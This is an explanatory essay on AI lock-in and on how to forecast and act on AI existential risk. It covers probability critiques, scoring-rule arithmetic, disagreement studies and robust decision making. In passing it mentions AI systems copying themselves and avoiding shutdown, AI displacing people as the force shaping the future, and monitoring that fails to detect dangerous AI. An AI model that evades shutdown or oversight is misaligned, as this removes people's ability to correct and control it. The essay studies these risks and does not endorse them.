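Advanced AI might make different paths lead to the same outcome by keeping institutions the same for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI would make this technically feasible. Human institutions change partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers and officials sometimes disobey. AI systems need not age, and an institution run by them could keep exact copies of its original goals and have loyal systems enforce them. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

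Copying a record can make it much more likely to survive. Suppose a record has a 1% chance each year of becoming corrupted. A single copy will last about 100 years on average. If the institution keeps nine copies and corrects them every year by majority vote, it loses the original only if at least five are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about 1 in 80 million if the errors are independent. But one flaw in the software that checks the copies could corrupt all nine at once.

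Perfect records may not be enough either. The institution would have to decide what its founders' goals imply in situations they never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that it could consult digital copies of the founders' minds, but those copies might disagree, or change their views when they learned something new. If Popper was right that nobody can predict future knowledge, the founders couldn't test their goals against it. Rival institutions might also fight each other, with results that none of them could foresee.

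The more basic objection is that an outcome can be feasible without being likely. Nazi leaders promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. They had none of this technology, so their failure doesn't show that a later attempt would fail, but it does show that a regime can seek permanence and fall far short of it. The great powers may also never agree to set up such an institution, or may agree only to one that people can change.

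Even if lock-in did happen, it would not help a forecaster in 2026 much because, as with Pólya's urn, the later results can be predicted only after the early ones. A forecaster living after the institution had taken control might foresee its laws for thousands of years, though perhaps not its music. Before then, the outcome would depend on who led in AI, what they wanted and whom they had to bargain with, so the effects of accidents, which might otherwise fade within a generation, could become permanent.

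## Should anyone put probabilities on such outcomes, and how can people act without reliable ones?

Many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction give a probability instead of claiming that the answer is obvious. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The columnist Harford, who reports both remarks, wonders whether swapping such numbers helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one.

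### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by reasoning from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think none of these works for human extinction.

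An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers, or reference class, might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that no reference class can be used to estimate its odds.

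A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Physicists can estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with people losing control of it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and a good record on one kind of question is no reason to trust it on a very different kind. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would be no reason to expect them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess isn't such a reason, even when an expert makes it.

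Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. More than two years later, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous, but that Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel on AI and thinks it extremely valuable. They would like more forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, provided the questions are meaningful. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

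### A forecaster who never says less than 1%

Their most technical claim is that no track record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts must each make before F has a 95% chance of the better score?

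Narayanan and Kapoor put the answer at around a trillion with the Brier score and around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. But they assume that F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck rather than from G's small fault. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then agree on 99% of them, and those questions would not affect who was ahead.

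The calculation for the same questions is short. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01, and p the true probability. When p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, including those on which they agree, F's advantage is ε³/3, or about 0.00000033. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about ε²/√3, or 0.000058. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε³/3, with a standard deviation of √N × ε²/√3. F has roughly a 95% chance of being ahead once her expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which happens when

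N = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000.

With the logarithmic score, the average advantage is about ε²/4 and the standard deviation about ε/2, so N is 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000.

Roughly 100,000 questions would therefore be enough under either score. Of 81,000 questions, only about 810 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About four of those events would happen, while G's forecasts imply about eight, and the test depends entirely on detecting that difference.

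This is still far more than people can manage. The existential risk tournament had 172 questions. An AI system could answer 100,000. Organisers would need only about a thousand if they asked just about very unlikely events, but they would have to know in advance which events were that unlikely. The number of questions needed also grows quickly as G's minimum forecast falls. If he never went below 0.01%, catching him would take about 800 million questions. So Narayanan and Kapoor enormously overstate the difficulty, but they are right that nobody can check these forecasts in practice. Even a forecaster who passed the test would have shown skill only on ordinary rare events.

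They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so one who is unsure has a reason to choose a figure near the top of her range. This argument seems weaker. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million, the scoring rule rewards her for saying 5%. She should also use 5% when placing a bet, so the rule isn't making her exaggerate.

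### What the numbers are good for

Forecasters reply that numbers make it easier to spot assumptions that words can hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid, and says she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times her total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had called the risk "negligible" and said an attack would make her "more concerned".

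Probabilities also let people follow changes of opinion. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A reader who distrusted the 34% could still have learned something from the rise. This is a good argument for putting probabilities on questions where news arrives every week, but it is less convincing for extinction, because people don't agree on what most of the news implies.

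Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is small, either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in a footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, and people who believe that AI companies are risking everyone's lives will think the companies should bear the burden.

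Véliz takes the spread of estimates as evidence of ignorance. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she writes, in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. These views are hard to reconcile, because judging which figures are closer requires some idea of the answer.

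Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised what may be a more serious problem, which is that estimates of AI risk lack a clear starting point. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. Forecasters can't leave out human efforts to control AI in the same way, because people build it, and making it do what they want is part of making a product that sells. So when someone puts the risk at 10%, it is often unclear what they assume companies and governments will do.

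### Choosing the past cases

Some people have looked for reference classes anyway. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of measures and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. The table gives his results for five kinds of past case.

| Past cases | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
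| Species that died out after a far more capable one appeared | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The average in the first row is more than 1,200 times the average in the second. Freitas-Groff's overall figure ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

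Even a single row depends on judgement. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate is zero, and he has to make an assumption about the rate before looking at the record. The one he chose gives the next threatening invention a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction after n that did not. Counting seven such inventions gives about 6%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%. Another standard assumption gives 1/(n + 2), which is 11% after seven.

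Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the figures as a starting point. He thinks it shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate, and this seems right. For example, anyone very worried about AI is probably thinking of what people did to other animals. He also notes that most of the reference classes don't support odds of extinction above 50%. This is only partly reassuring, because we could not have survived to record a threat that killed everyone.

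### Eight weeks of argument

If stating probabilities exposes people's assumptions, those who disagree should be able to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

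At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

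One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

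FRI traces much of this disagreement to broader views of how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when people arrived. A benchmark score in 2030 can't settle which view is right. In a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and drew up 75 questions meant to be more informative.

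The groups may have disagreed less about what to do than about the odds. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason why policy should be different for a 1% chance of most people dying than for a 25% chance.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

Another approach is to forecast disasters short of extinction, since survivors could count the losses. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, the forecast chance of the largest disaster is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The forecast chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%.

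The frequency of small disasters may help us estimate the frequency of larger ones, as it does for asteroid impacts. But the estimate depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose that AI causes a disaster killing a thousand people once a decade. Going from a thousand deaths to a billion takes six tenfold increases. If disasters become three times rarer with each increase, one that kills a billion people will happen about once in 7,000 years. If they become ten times rarer, it will happen once in ten million years. The size and frequency of asteroid impacts follow from physics, but a terrorist using a chatbot and an AI system taking over the world have little in common, so the rate of one may not predict the rate of the other.

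Choosing which forecasters to rely on is also risky. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. The best AI and human forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. To study questions about cause and effect, FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Like Music Lab, the game lets researchers compare repeated histories, which they can't do in the real world.

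Other surveys give much more alarming results, partly because they set lower thresholds for catastrophe. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses or a collapse of privacy. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. These forecasts can be checked in four years, although people may disagree about whether some outcomes, such as a collapse of privacy, have occurred.

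### Acting on a range

To decide whether to act, people often need to know only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the disaster's probability is p, the programme saves p × 0.5 × $1 trillion on average, so it is worth its cost when p is above 0.2%. Someone who puts p at 20% should support it, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should not. If the programme cost only $100 million, the threshold would be 0.02%, and both should support it even though they still disagree about the odds.

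People can still do this calculation under Knightian uncertainty if they can agree on a range of probabilities. When the threshold falls inside the range, they need another rule. They could assume the highest probability of disaster in the range, but if the disaster is large enough, that rule will justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and counting everyone who might ever be born makes the number far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

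### Plans that work in several futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed another method, now called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test each policy in many possible futures, instead of predicting one future and finding the best policy for it. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of these futures, search for those in which it fails, and revise it to deal with them. The usual measure is regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any policy could have achieved in the same future.

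A small example with made-up scores shows how it works. Each cell gives a policy's result, with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 20 (0) | −100 (90) | 90 |
| Strict limits now | 4 (6) | 5 (15) | −10 (0) | 15 |
| Monitor, and limit if necessary | 9 (1) | 16 (4) | −20 (10) | 10 |

Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy in any column. For people who prefer to use probabilities, it also has the highest average score if the first two futures are equally likely and the chance of the dangerous future is between about 3% and 44%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% can therefore support the same policy.

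The method works best when policies can change as evidence arrives, which isn't always possible. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The same problem arises in Pólya's urn, where the early draws matter most and nobody can foresee them.

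Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct. A court that allows AI-drafted contracts for a trial period can change its mind, but this becomes much harder once every law firm has dismissed the people who used to draft contracts. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. A six-week delay in training can't be undone either, but the harm it does is limited. Collingridge's advice therefore favours small delays over irreversible releases, though a long ban could also become hard to lift once officials and rival firms depend on it.

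### Which unknown effects can people ignore?

Every choice has consequences that nobody can foresee. A person who stops to help someone across the road delays a few drivers, which changes whom they meet and eventually which people are born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such effects need not trouble anyone. There is no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future tyrant than that not helping will, so the possibilities cancel out and the person can base her decision on the effects she can foresee.

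But Greaves thinks the cancelling fails when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that saves children's lives. Saving them may affect the size of the population, which may be good or bad for later generations, with serious arguments for each view. She calls this complex cluelessness and doesn't claim to have a full solution.

Delaying AI raises both kinds of question. A delay will change which engineers meet and marry, but nobody needs to take that into account. It may also give safety researchers more time, or let a less careful developer take the lead. These two effects don't cancel out just because their sizes are unknown. Someone has to judge which is larger, which depends partly on how far behind the less careful developers are.

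### Scenarios and triggers

A 2026 RAND report, largely drafted by language models, applies similar ideas to AGI. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could prepare for AGI in the same way. Some investments, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on one timetable, and governments should state which timetable they are assuming and what evidence would make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research.

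Different policies would require different evidence. Security measures should be based on what a system can do in tests, before anyone sells it, while help for workers can be based on actual job losses. But a retraining scheme takes years to set up, so governments would have to build it before they knew whether anyone needed it.

Sarma and colleagues are less confident about triggers later in the same report. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy dramatically. They therefore warn against automatic trip wires and suggest using the indicators to organise regular reviews. Reviews are more realistic, but a government that can always reinterpret the evidence may never act on it.

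A scenario can also be useful where an accurate forecast isn't. Harford describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hardly considered whether people would get it from the company's mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. In a more recent "pre-mortem", researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center imagined that terrorists had used AI in a major attack and asked what went wrong. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the model involved would probably be a poorly protected commercial one or one that anybody can download. A regulator can act on that without knowing the chance of an attack.

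### Likelihood comes back in

Casper's "probably" is still a judgement of likelihood, and these methods involve many others. For example, RAND tells planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. An alien invasion would meet the last two criteria, so planners can exclude it only by judging it too unlikely.

The table of policies has the same weakness. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which AI is dangerous and monitoring doesn't detect the danger, so that monitoring scores −100, the same as waiting, while strict limits still score −10. The largest regret for monitoring rises from 10 to 90, and strict limits become the most robust policy. If she adds another future, in which strict limits hand control of AI to a hostile government, they may look worst. She can't include every future she can imagine, and when she leaves one out, she is treating its probability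 as close to zero.

Defenders of robust decision making can reply that it leaves this judgement until the end, where people can see it. The analyst shows which futures would make a policy fail, then asks whether they are likely enough to matter. This helps because it is easier to judge whether a probability is above or below 3% than to estimate the probability itself. But people still have to decide which it is. With the made-up scores in the table, someone who accepted the sceptics' 0.12% would wait, while someone who accepted the concerned group's 20% would monitor, and eight weeks of argument barely changed either group's estimate.
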